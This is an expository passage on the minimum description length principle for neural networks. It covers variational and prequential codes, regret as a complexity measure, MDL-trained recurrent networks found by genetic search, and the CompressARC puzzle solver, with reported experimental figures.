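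Graves trained a speech recogniser with 139,536 weights to identify phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The error rate was 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training, and the weights took an average of 0.53 bits each. The network and the training transcriptions together took 29% of the bits that the transcriptions would have needed without a model. Removing the 78% of weights whose probability distributions gave zero a relatively high probability, and then retraining, lowered the error rate to 23.3%. Graves warned that the prior must have few parameters, because otherwise it could hold information about the training data that the bit count would leave out.

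The objective also prevents memorisation. Blier and Ollivier used it to train a network on MNIST with random labels. Ordinary training can fit such labels, but with this objective the weights ended up with no information about them, and the total description stayed as long as the labels alone. With the true labels, the total description was far shorter, and the weights accounted for about half of it.

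Researchers now mostly use the same formula to train Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over weights to express uncertainty. They minimise the code length in order to make the model's confidence reliable. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), Shen, Daheim and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, and large image classifiers this way. Their optimiser matched or outperformed Adam, a standard optimiser, with nearly the same amount of computation, and gave better estimates of uncertainty. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) applies the formula only to small sets of weights added to adapt an existing language model. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) uses the MDL interpretation to explain which distribution over weights a well-calibrated model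 should have.

### Why the variational code is too long

The best variational code that Blier and Ollivier found for the CIFAR-10 labels took 89,000 bits, about half the length of the uncompressed labels. But the network used in that code classified fewer than 70% of test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceeded 90%. The prequential code was also much shorter. Minimising the variational code length had led to small networks that cross-validation would have rejected.

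Some of the excess comes from the shape of Q. By Bayes' rule, the variational code length equals that of the Bayesian mixture code plus KL(Q‖posterior), where the posterior is the exact distribution over weights given the prior and the data. Most implementations give each weight an independent bell curve, which ignores that a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. For the coin with bias 1/2 + ab, independent bell curves for a and b can't spread along the line of equivalent pairs, so both must be narrow. The description then takes about 10 bits instead of 5, and the code loses the saving that redundant weights should provide.

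A single set of bell curves also covers only one of many equivalent networks. A layer of 200 hidden units has 200! equivalent orderings, and counting all of them in the mixture code saves about 1,245 bits. Correlated noise makes the code longer, so Hinton and van Camp hoped that training would find solutions that independent noise describes well, but they had not yet tested this.

Spare units also lengthen the description. A weight takes no bits only if its distribution matches the prior, and it then adds the prior's full noise to the unit it feeds. To keep this noise out of the predictions, that unit's outgoing weights must stay close to zero. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, keeping one outgoing weight near zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 2.6 bits. A larger network therefore starts with a longer description, even if it could eventually make better predictions.

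The result also depends on the prior. Under the same prior, centring a weight at 5 instead of 0 adds 18 bits, however useful the weight is. Blier and Ollivier doubt that the prior explains the poor result, because several Gaussian priors gave them similar code lengths. They suspect that the optimiser may have missed better settings, that independent bell curves may be too crude, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be long for such networks.

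## Coding the data while the network learns

Alice can avoid describing the weights if Bob trains the network. He starts with no labels, but each part of her message that he decodes gives him some, and he can use these to train a network for decoding the next part. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed judging statistical methods by step-by-step forecasts of this kind. He called the approach prequential, short for "predictive sequential". The prequential code applies it to compression.

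### How Bob gets the network

Alice and Bob both have all the images. They first agree on a network and its starting weights, a training procedure with a fixed stopping rule, a seed for any random choices during training, and where to divide the labels into blocks.

1. Alice encodes the first block of labels with equal probabilities for all classes, and Bob decodes it.
2. Alice and Bob each train the network on all the labels that Bob has so far. They use the same data, procedure and seed, so they get identical weights.
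3. Alice encodes the next block with this network's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels are left.

Suppose there are 7,000 images in ten classes, and the network's predictions improve as in this table:

| Block | Labels in block | Network that encodes it | Bits per label | Bits for block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | None | 3.32 | 3,322 |
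| 2 | 2,000 | Trained on the first 1,000 labels | 2.00 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | Trained on the first 3,000 labels | 1.00 | 4,000 |

The total is 11,322 bits, compared with 23,253 if every label were coded with equal probabilities. Bob now has all 7,000 labels, so he can run the training procedure once more and get exactly the same final weights as Alice. Alice doesn't need to send any more bits for this, however many weights the network has.

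If Bob had held the final network from the start, Alice might have needed only 700 bits for the labels. The other 10,622 bits are the regret of the prequential code. Blier and Ollivier interpret this regret as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the labels.

The same method works for coin tosses. One rule is to predict heads with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t tosses. For heads, heads, tails, the outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, so the sequence has probability 1/12 and takes 3.58 bits. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) point out in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* that this rule makes the same predictions as a Bayesian average over all biases with a uniform prior. The code length is therefore exactly that of the mixture code, or 886.1 bits for 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Nobody can compute the average over all possible weights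 of a network, but training a network is routine.

### Why memorising doesn't help

The network is tested on each label before it trains on that label. *Prequential Analysis* compares this with cross-validation, in which two observations can each be used to forecast the other. A prequential forecast uses only earlier observations.

This difference matters when a dataset contains duplicates. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) gives the example of a photo collection with at least three copies of every picture. If a tenth of the collection serves as a test set, nearly every test photo also has a copy in the training set, so a program that only memorises will look almost perfect. Under the prequential code, the program must encode each photo's label the first time the photo appears, when memorisation doesn't help.

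Random labels can't be compressed this way either. A network that has memorised 3,000 of them has learned nothing about the next 4,000, so it needs at least 3.32 bits per label on average to code them. A confident network needs more. If it always gives one of the ten classes a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, it will be right a tenth of the time and use an average of 5.9 bits per label.

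Blier and Ollivier used the variational code in their random-label experiment, but the counting argument against compressing such labels applies to every code, including the prequential one.

### Short codes from accurate networks

Blier and Ollivier's 2018 experiments changed the view of whether large networks compress their data. Until then, descriptions of accurate image classifiers had mostly been longer than the labels, and the variational code had favoured small networks with poor accuracy. Their main results, in thousands of bits, were:

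| Code | MNIST labels | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

For the variational code on MNIST, the paper's text and a second table give 24.1 instead of 22.2, with an accuracy of 95.5%. The prequential code is more than five times shorter than either figure. It averages only 0.07 bits per MNIST label, which covers the whole process by which Bob obtains a network with eight convolutional layers.

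Standard theory does not predict such a gap, because the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have nearly the same length for regular models. Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions behind this result. The length of the prequential code depends on how well the network predicts new labels at each stage of training. A network that learns quickly from few examples therefore gets a short code, however many weights it has.

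Blier and Ollivier trained one CIFAR-10 network in two ways, and it compressed the labels better when training used batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, and randomly altered copies of the training images. A prequential code length therefore scores the training procedure as well as the network, and engineers can use it to choose between architectures or learning rates. But within each training run, gradient descent still minimises the ordinary loss, so using the code does not steer it towards weights with a shorter description. Alice also cannot use the code to send a network that someone else trained by an unknown procedure.

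### The cost of retraining

If Alice and Bob retrained the network after every MNIST label, they would need 60,000 training runs, with training sets totalling 1.8 billion examples. Blier and Ollivier retrained only when the number of labels had doubled, starting with 8 and ending with 32,768. This takes 13 runs, with training sets totalling 65,528 examples. But Alice and Bob then have to code the last 27,232 labels with a network that has seen just over half the data.

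To keep the network up to date with less computation, Bornschein and colleagues trained a single network continuously on small batches. They recorded the loss on each new batch before training on it and a selection of earlier examples. They included the earlier examples because a network trained only on recent data tends to get worse at predicting older data.

Large datasets may not fit in a computer's working memory, so Bornschein and colleagues introduced replay streams. The program keeps 25 to 100 reading positions in the stored data, and each position supplies one old example for each new one the program reads. After t examples, each position has a 1/t chance of jumping back to the beginning. This makes all earlier examples about equally likely to be replayed, and the program never has to search the disk for them.

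They also added forward calibration, which adjusts a single number that controls how confident the predictions are. After each new batch, the program changes this number slightly to fit the labels it has just seen. This takes almost no extra computation.

Bornschein and colleagues report code lengths in natural logarithms. In bits, their best results compare with earlier ones as follows:

| Labels | Earlier result, retraining in blocks | Continuous training with replay |
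|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,100 | 3,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,300 | 31,900 |
| ImageNet | 4.8 million | 2.8 million |

Much of this improvement came from better training techniques. With replay but without three of these techniques, the CIFAR-10 labels took 46,700 bits, slightly more than in Blier and Ollivier's experiment. Adding all three saved 13,000 bits. Standardising the weights of the convolutional layers saved the most, 8,500 bits on its own, while forward calibration saved about 900. Replay mainly kept the computation manageable. The best CIFAR-10 run took 5.9 × 10^15 arithmetic operations, compared with 8.0 × 10^15 for the best ordinary training run of the same network.

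Larger networks often did better throughout the sequence. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, narrowing the network lengthened the code from the start, when there were few examples to learn from.

With a large computing budget, retraining from scratch still gave a shorter code for CIFAR-100 than continuous training. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that this is due to a known problem, in which a network trained first on part of the data predicts less well than one trained on all of it from the start. After continuous training, one CIFAR-100 network misclassified 32.0% of test images, compared with 28.1% after ordinary training. Ordinary training also often reduces the learning rate towards the end, and it isn't obvious how to do this when new data keep arriving.

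### Poor early predictions

The network makes its first predictions after seeing very little data, and the bits used to encode that early data stay in the total. Van Erven and colleagues call the result the catch-up phenomenon. They encoded Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with two simple models, one predicting each character from the character before it and the other from the previous two. The second model has many more probabilities to learn. After 100,000 characters, it had used about 40,000 bits more than the first. From then on it predicted better, but its total didn't fall below the first model's until about 310,000 characters. Between those points, choosing the model with the shorter total meant choosing the worse predictor.

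Their remedy, the switch distribution, averages over sequences of models instead of single models. One such sequence uses the simpler model for the first 100,000 characters and the more complex one afterwards. The combined code starts to follow the more complex model almost as soon as that model predicts better.

Blier and Ollivier found the same problem in networks. Their best CIFAR-10 network predicted labels better than chance after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length stayed above that of giving every label equal probability until 5,000. They then let Alice choose the best of four predictors for each block and tell Bob which. Sending each choice took about 2 bits, and the method reduced the total from 45,300 to 34,600 bits. Choosing how long to train a single network at each stage gave nearly the same total, 34,900 bits.

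Early losses can also distinguish models that perform similarly on validation data. Bornschein and colleagues made colour images by combining three MNIST digits, one each in red, green and blue, and labelled each image with its red digit. With 100,000 examples, networks that received one, two or all three colours performed almost equally well on held-out images, so ordinary validation gave no clear reason to prefer one. The network that received only red produced a code about 430 bits shorter than the others did. Most of this saving came from the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

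### The order of the data

The order of the tosses makes no difference for the coin rule above. Tails, heads, heads gets probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which again multiply to 1/12. Order does matter when training a network. If Alice sent the labels of all the MNIST 0s first, the network would learn to answer "0" every time, and the labels of the first 1s would then take many bits to send. Researchers therefore usually shuffle the data, but different shuffles still give somewhat different totals.

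In *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, He and Lin (2020) presented MNIST one digit at a time to networks that had to encode the images themselves. They measured forgetting as the extra bits needed to encode earlier images after the network had moved on to later digits. Networks that retrained on all the earlier images forgot almost nothing, but each round of retraining took longer than the last.

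The order within each example also matters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that records of chess games were harder for language models to predict when the final board position came before the moves than when it came after them. Models trained on the harder order also absorbed more information. A reader can work out the final position from the moves by simple rules, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder.

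When data have a natural order, the prequential code can measure how well a network adapts to change. Bornschein and colleagues applied it to 37 million photographs in the order people took them, with the location as the label. Replaying all earlier examples about equally often had given the shortest codes on shuffled datasets, but favouring recent photographs worked better here.

Flood and Lió object in *Prechastic Coding* that the prequential code can use only the beginning of the dataset at each stage of training, which may not be the best way to learn. Their alternative guides the network through a series of noisy intermediate steps and rivals the prequential code in some of their experiments.

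### What the regret measures

The regret is the sum of the network's excess losses while it learns, so it is small for a model that the network can learn from few examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict which features a network will rely on. Suppose a network can classify images by colour, with a regret of 500 bits and a loss of 0.6 bits per label, or by shape, with a regret of 3,000 bits and a loss of 0.1 bits per label. Colour gives the shorter description for fewer than 5,000 images, and shape for more than 5,000.

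Marty and colleagues tested such predictions on coloured MNIST digits, where colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the label. In a second set of experiments, small watermarks were a reliable clue during training but hard to learn. They calculated the dataset size at which one feature should replace another and compared it with the size at which trained networks switched features. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. The result supports using the regret as a measure of complexity, at least when the features are easy to separate.

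The regret is only an estimate of how many bits the weights need. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives two reasons. First, Alice's total and the final network's code length are both upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper bounds may not be one. Second, even if a program of that length can produce the weights, it might take far longer to run than the original training. Regret estimates are typically several times larger than those from the requential code, which describes a trained model directly. Blier and Ollivier's switching experiment shows the same uncertainty, because the code became 10,700 bits shorter even though Bob could end up with the same final network.

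Yang and colleagues make the connection between regret and weights more precise. Imagine keeping the training images fixed, repeatedly drawing new labels for them from the true source, and training a network each time. Some final weights θ would occur more often than others, and their frequencies define a code for the weights. Under a condition explained below, Yang and colleagues prove that

average regret ≥ H(θ | images) − H(θ | images, labels),

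where H is the entropy, or average code length, of the weights. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the weights to someone who has only the images. The second subtracts the part that comes from random choices during training, as in the bits-back argument. If training involves no such choices, the second term is zero.

The condition, called interpolation-genericity, requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer would. The observer knows the source and the training procedure, and has seen the images and the final weights. If eight equally likely sets of labels all lead to the same weights, the observer gives each set a probability of 1/8, so the final network must encode all the training labels in 3 bits or fewer.

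The condition fails if the network fits the training data poorly. It can also fail if the network memorises so much that its weights almost determine the labels, because the condition then requires a training loss of almost zero. Nobody can check the condition directly for a deep network, since they would need to know how often every possible set of labels leads to the same weights. It may also be harder to satisfy than it sounds, because changing one label changes the gradients and usually at least the last digits of some weights, so the exact weights may determine the labels almost completely.

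The theorem is also of limited use for judging the size of the weights' description, because its code for the weights assumes knowledge of the true source of the labels, which Alice and Bob don't have. If training involves no random choices, this description can't be longer than the uncertainty about the labels once the images are known. For clear photographs, that uncertainty is close to zero, however large the network is.

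Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on the number of test errors. Their proof has to count the bits that specify which examples from a combined pool belong to the training set, so the bound can exclude only outcomes less likely than any one particular split of the pool. A single unlucky split is enough to put all the mistakes in the test set, so for deterministic training the bound never excludes a test error of 100%.

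Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each on 15,000 images, varying the depth, batch size, penalty on large weights and random seed. They compared the regret with the generalisation gap, here the loss on test data minus the loss on training data. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.92. The best of the earlier measures they tested had a correlation of 0.84 with the gap, and a direct estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25. These figures exclude networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less.

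Some of this agreement follows from how the regret is defined. The prequential code measures the loss on each block before the network trains on it, and the regret subtracts the final network's training loss. Divided by the number of labels, the regret is therefore close to an average generalisation gap over the course of training. It has the practical advantage of needing no separate test set. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a related measure that subtracts the loss on test data instead of the training loss.

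The correlation was similarly strong for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, apart from three that fit less than a quarter of their training labels. Those three had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. A CIFAR-100 run typically took 8 to 16 hours on one A100 graphics processor. All the networks in both experiments were ResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers. Yang and colleagues have not tested transformers, and they note that large-scale pretraining may not produce the nearly perfect fit to the training data that their theorem requires.

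## Small networks trained for the shortest description

The prequential code leaves the training loss unchanged. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) instead makes the length of the two-part description the training objective. It minimises |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits that describe the network and |D:H| is the summed cross-entropy loss. Most of the paper's networks have about ten units, so Alice can write each one out in full, as she would a decision tree.

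### Writing a network out in bits

The networks are recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one symbol at a time and can carry values from one step to the next. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then applies a simple function to the sum. The description gives the number of units, then each unit's function, bias and outgoing connections. For each connection, it gives the destination, the weight and one bit indicating whether the value arrives immediately or at the next step.

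Describing a unit's function takes no bits if the unit passes on its sum unchanged. Squaring the sum takes 2 bits, an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid takes 4, and a jump from 0 to 1 takes 8. Lan and colleagues set these lengths by hand to match an intuitive idea of simplicity.

The code for a whole number starts with a run of 1s that gives the number of binary digits, followed by a 0 and then the digits. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 1110101. Every weight is a fraction, written as a sign bit followed by the codes for its numerator and denominator. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses the same code and compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The first is 1/10, which takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 bits. The second is smaller but takes 1 + 23 + 33 = 57 bits, because as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000.

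The usual penalties rank these two weights in the opposite order because they depend on a weight's size, while the fraction code counts every digit. The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is 4.5 times as large for 0.1 as for 0.02234. The L2 penalty, which adds up their squares, is 20 times as large.

The variational code also uses more bits for more digits of precision, but it gives round numbers no shorter codes than other numbers. To count to 1,000 by repeatedly adding a weight of 1, a network needs that weight to be accurate to about three decimal places, and counting further requires more precision. The fraction code can encode a weight of exactly 1 in 7 bits, so it suits tasks that have an exact rule.

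### Searching by mutation

Gradient descent can't minimise |H| because |H| changes in jumps, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 125,000 random networks, divided among 250 separate groups called islands. These initial networks have no hidden units, which are the units between the inputs and the outputs.

On each island, the program repeatedly draws two networks at random and copies the one with the shorter total description. It makes a random change to the copy, which then replaces the other network. The change may add or remove a unit, connection or bias, alter the numerator or denominator of a weight, or give a unit a different function. Islands occasionally exchange a few networks but otherwise evolve separately, so the whole population doesn't settle too early on one mediocre design. After 25,000 generations, the program has tried about three billion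 networks, and it returns the best one.

### A network that counts exactly

One set of training data contained strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. After each a, another a followed with probability 0.7. The network had to predict each next symbol, including a marker for the end of the string, which it could predict correctly only by counting the a's. The 500 training strings had at most 22 a's each, while the test strings had up to 1,023.

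The network that the search found has a single hidden unit, which acts as a counter. Each a adds 2 to it and the bias subtracts 1, so the counter rises by 1. When the network reads a b, only the bias acts and the counter falls by 1. For aabb, its predictions are:

| Symbol just read | Counter | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
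| a | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output for the end marker is always about 0.0000003. To turn outputs into probabilities, the program sets negative ones to zero and divides each output by their sum. The end marker's probability is therefore close to zero while another output is positive, and becomes 1 once all the others are zero. Lan and colleagues prove that the network's probabilities are correct to within a millionth for strings of any length.

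To find out whether the objective or the search deserved the credit, they ran the same genetic algorithm with other objectives on the same task:

| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Test loss, bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network description only | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Data only | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| Data plus L1 penalty | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Data plus L2 penalty | 6 | 33 | infinite |
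| Data plus network description (MDL) | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

The MDL network reached the lowest possible test loss. The network with no connections gave each of the three symbols the same probability. Two others had an infinite test loss because they gave zero probability to symbols that did occur. The other trained networks all fit the training strings slightly better than the MDL network did, so their higher test losses came from learning accidents of the sample.

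With 500 training strings, the search also found networks with perfect accuracy for several other languages. One language requires equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, and another requires as many c's as a's and b's together. The network for the second uses one counter, though two would seem necessary. Another network learned binary addition from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. It keeps track of the carried digit, and Lan and colleagues prove that it can add numbers of any length. None of the 84 conventional set-ups they tried got more than 79.4% of the digits right.

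On the strings of a's and b's, the best conventional network scores almost as well, with 99.8% accuracy on the predictable symbols. But a network that always predicted another b after the first one would score about the same, because it would miss only the end of each string, about one prediction in 500.

The search did worse when it had to find a larger network. Strings with matching brackets of two kinds, such as [()], require a stack, which is a memory of the order in which the brackets opened. Lan and colleagues built a network with a stack by hand, and its total description for 20,000 strings was 147,804 bits. The best network the search found took 148,497 bits and made mistakes, even though they had doubled the population. As in the phonology experiments, comparison with the expected answer shows that the fault lay in the search, which missed the correct network even though its description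 was shorter. Lan and colleagues suggest that half a stack may be no use, which would leave the search without gradual improvements to follow.

### The exact solution under the usual losses

These free-form networks are unusual, so Lan, Chemla and Katzir studied a standard recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024). An LSTM has a built-in memory, and units called gates control what enters, stays in and leaves it. The researchers set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it counts a's and b's exactly, and called this the golden network. They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent, using 3,360 combinations of settings.

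The best of the trained LSTMs, whose training strings had up to 21 a's, handled every string with up to 72. It had developed an imprecise counter, and from 73 a's on it began to accept strings with one b too few. Its accuracy over all lengths up to 1,500 was 77.3%.

The scores suggest that this was not bad luck in training. The first row of the table below gives the average loss per symbol. The penalised losses use a coefficient of 1, and each figure is the lowest found in the network's neighbourhood.

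| Objective | Near the golden network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy plus L1 penalty | 2,480 | 163 |
| Cross-entropy plus L2 penalty | 372,000 | 420 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy alone hardly distinguishes the golden network from the trained one. Another LSTM, trained with no penalty and no early stopping, got down to 0.357 but had an accuracy of only 65%. It had fitted the frequencies in the sample instead of the true probabilities. The golden network scores far worse than the trained one under L1 and L2, and scores better only under MDL.

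The L1 and L2 results follow from how the golden network works. Its gates must be fully open or fully closed, or the network will gradually lose count, and this takes large weights. Lan, Chemla and Katzir used 127, which takes 19 bits in their code, because 128 would take 21. But each such weight adds 16,129 to the L2 penalty. Even with a coefficient of one millionth, the penalty would be about as large as the entire cross-entropy, so no realistic tuning would make L2 favour this network. Smaller changes to the network can do little harm, though. The network with the lowest L2 score in its neighbourhood was still 99.87% accurate.

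An LSTM of this size has about 100 weights, too many to check every combination of values. To see whether the golden network was a minimum, Lan, Chemla and Katzir changed its weights along two random directions and calculated the scores at 2,601 points. The golden network had the lowest MDL score of these points.

Being lowest on such a map is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a step in a random direction turns simple weights such as 0 and 127 into long fractions. Almost any network with simple weights would therefore come out lowest, even one that counts wrongly. The difference between 3,920 and 5,880 bits is more informative, since the two networks fit the data equally well and nearly all of the difference comes from the weights. But ordinary training doesn't favour weights that are short fractions, and careful rounding might have removed many of the trained network's extra bits.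 Lan, Chemla and Katzir also acknowledge that a network with an even better MDL score and worse accuracy could exist elsewhere.

### Starting from a correct network

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages. The easier ones require counting, while others require a stack or come closer to natural language. Their Toy English has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep" and "dogs chase dogs dogs chase", where the last two words describe the dogs being chased.

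For each language, they took a correct network, either found by earlier searches or built by hand, and put it into the starting population of a genetic algorithm along with random networks. They then ran the search on 500 training strings with MDL, L1, L2 or no penalty. Even without a penalty, networks were limited to three times the description length of the correct one. If an objective is suitable, the search should keep the correct network or find an equally good one.

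In a second experiment, every starting network was a copy of the correct one, and the search could change only weights and biases. The table gives the test loss of the final networks as a percentage above the theoretical optimum. The first number in each cell comes from the search over whole networks, and the second from the search over only weights and biases.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
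|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| Toy English | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

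When only the weights can change, the gaps almost disappear for the three counting languages, regardless of the penalty. A fixed network with one or two counters can memorise little. The gaps remain large for Toy English and, without MDL, substantial for two kinds of bracket.

On Toy English, the search without a penalty found a network that encoded the training strings in 90 fewer bits than the MDL network but took 2,211 more bits to describe. MDL minimises the sum of the two lengths, so it rules out such a trade. MDL also shortened the handmade network from 870 bits to 414.

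The sizes of the gaps depend partly on an arbitrary choice. Many of the final networks gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with a probability of 10^−10, which adds about 33 bits to the loss each time such a symbol occurs. In the search over whole networks, all four Toy English results needed this correction, so even the MDL network gave zero probability to a symbol that the grammar allows.

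For strings with two kinds of bracket, MDL moved away from the correct network, which used a stack. That network took 579 bits, and the strings took another 2,122. MDL chose a 327-bit network that encoded the strings in 2,130 bits, so the total fell by 243 bits while the predictions got slightly worse. The correct network was already in the search's population, so this was not a search failure. With only 500 strings, the stack saves fewer bits than its description adds, just as stating a coin's slight bias can take more bits than it saves. With Lan and colleagues' 20,000 strings, the stack did give the shorter total. MDL can therefore favour an exact rule only when there are enough data for the rule to save more bits than its description adds.

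### What these experiments leave untested

Abudy and colleagues started from correct networks to test the objective without depending on the search. But a search that keeps a correct network when given one might never find it unaided. The 2021 experiments started from random networks and succeeded with counters but failed with the stack, one of the cases where the later study started from a correct network.

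In a third experiment, Abudy and colleagues took the correct networks for the three counting languages and trained them by gradient descent with L1, with L2 and without a penalty. Test loss was then between 0.1% and 5.0% above the optimum. The worst results came with L1 and L2, whose coefficients were fixed at 1, although an engineer would normally tune them. Without a penalty, the networks hardly changed, and the gap grew by at most 0.2 percentage points. These results show that the usual objectives don't keep a network at the exact solution. The experiment didn't include training with MDL, so how gradient descent would behave with it remains unknown.

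The weights also show why this experiment left MDL out. In the simplest case, they took 274 bits to encode before training and more than 5,000 afterwards, although the predictions had barely changed. If a weight moves from 1 to 1.0001, its code grows from 7 bits to 59, and a tiny further step may shorten or lengthen it again. An optimiser therefore can't use the slope of the code length to find the simple fractions.

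Genetic search avoids this problem but takes much more computation. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks were small enough to draw on a page. The gradient-descent runs finished within an hour on a personal computer. Abudy and colleagues say their main limitation is that the objective is not differentiable, and they call for smooth approximations that still favour simple networks.

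The researchers also supplied some of the operations that make a short description possible. For two kinds of bracket, they let units multiply their inputs and take remainders after division by 3, as their handmade stack does. Without these operations, the stack might take too many bits to be worth describing.

### Compressing one puzzle at a time

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, made a description length smooth enough for gradient descent by counting the bits needed to describe a network's input instead of its weights. Their system, CompressARC, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of how quickly a system picks up new rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and has two guesses.

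CompressARC has no pretraining and learns from no other puzzles. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and trains a network with 76,000 of them to reproduce all the grids it can see. The network's input, z, is a set of random numbers whose means μ and variances Σ also change during training. The objective is

KL(N(μ, Σ)‖N(0, I)) + cross-entropy of the known grids,

where N(μ, Σ) is the distribution of z and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve for each number. This is the variational code again, applied to inputs.

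Suppose Alice and Bob share a long numbered list of random inputs drawn from standard normal distributions. Alice picks one that could plausibly have come from her own distribution and sends Bob its number, which takes about as many bits as the KL divergence. Bob feeds this input to the network, and Alice sends corrections for the known grids, which take as many bits as the cross-entropy. The network also fills in the missing grid, which can take any value. If the description is short because it captures the rule, that grid should follow the rule too. Searching the list would take far too long, so CompressARC calculates the expected length of the message without producing it.

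The network treats all colours alike and treats rotated or reflected versions of a puzzle alike. Any information that distinguishes red from blue must therefore come from z, where it takes bits. In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on whether the box is at the top, bottom, left or right. After training, nearly all parts of z held no information. The rest contained the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions.

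CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles, given about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. A U-Net, a conventional image network, solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles when trained under the same restrictions. CompressARC took third place in the ARC Prize competition's paper awards, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

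CompressARC differs from the U-Net in both objective and architecture, so comparing them can't show how much MDL contributed. Liao and Gu designed the layers by hand, using the training puzzles as a guide, and believe these layers give CompressARC its individual abilities. It can crop grids, fill gaps and connect dots with lines, but it can't rotate shapes, repeat an operation many times or count. Lan and colleagues' network can count with one hidden unit.

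The objective also leaves out the network's weights, which would make up most of the description. At 32 bits each, they would take 2.4 million bits, more than a hundred times as many as writing out seven of the largest grids colour by colour. Liao and Gu call this omission "somewhat reckless". In one puzzle, a part of z lost most of its information during training while the answer stayed the same, and they think the weights had memorised that information. They also count the cross-entropy more heavily than the KL term, so the objective isn't the length of any actual message, though minimising it often leads to the right answer.

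Once a part of z falls to zero information during gradient descent, the network stops learning to use it, and Liao and Gu never saw one recover. In some repeated runs on the puzzle with the boxes, this happened to a part that the solution needed, and CompressARC typically failed. Liao and Gu tried to prevent this by keeping the information above a minimum, but it didn't work. Hinton and van Camp met a similar problem in 1993, when applying the full penalty from the start made their network ignore its inputs.

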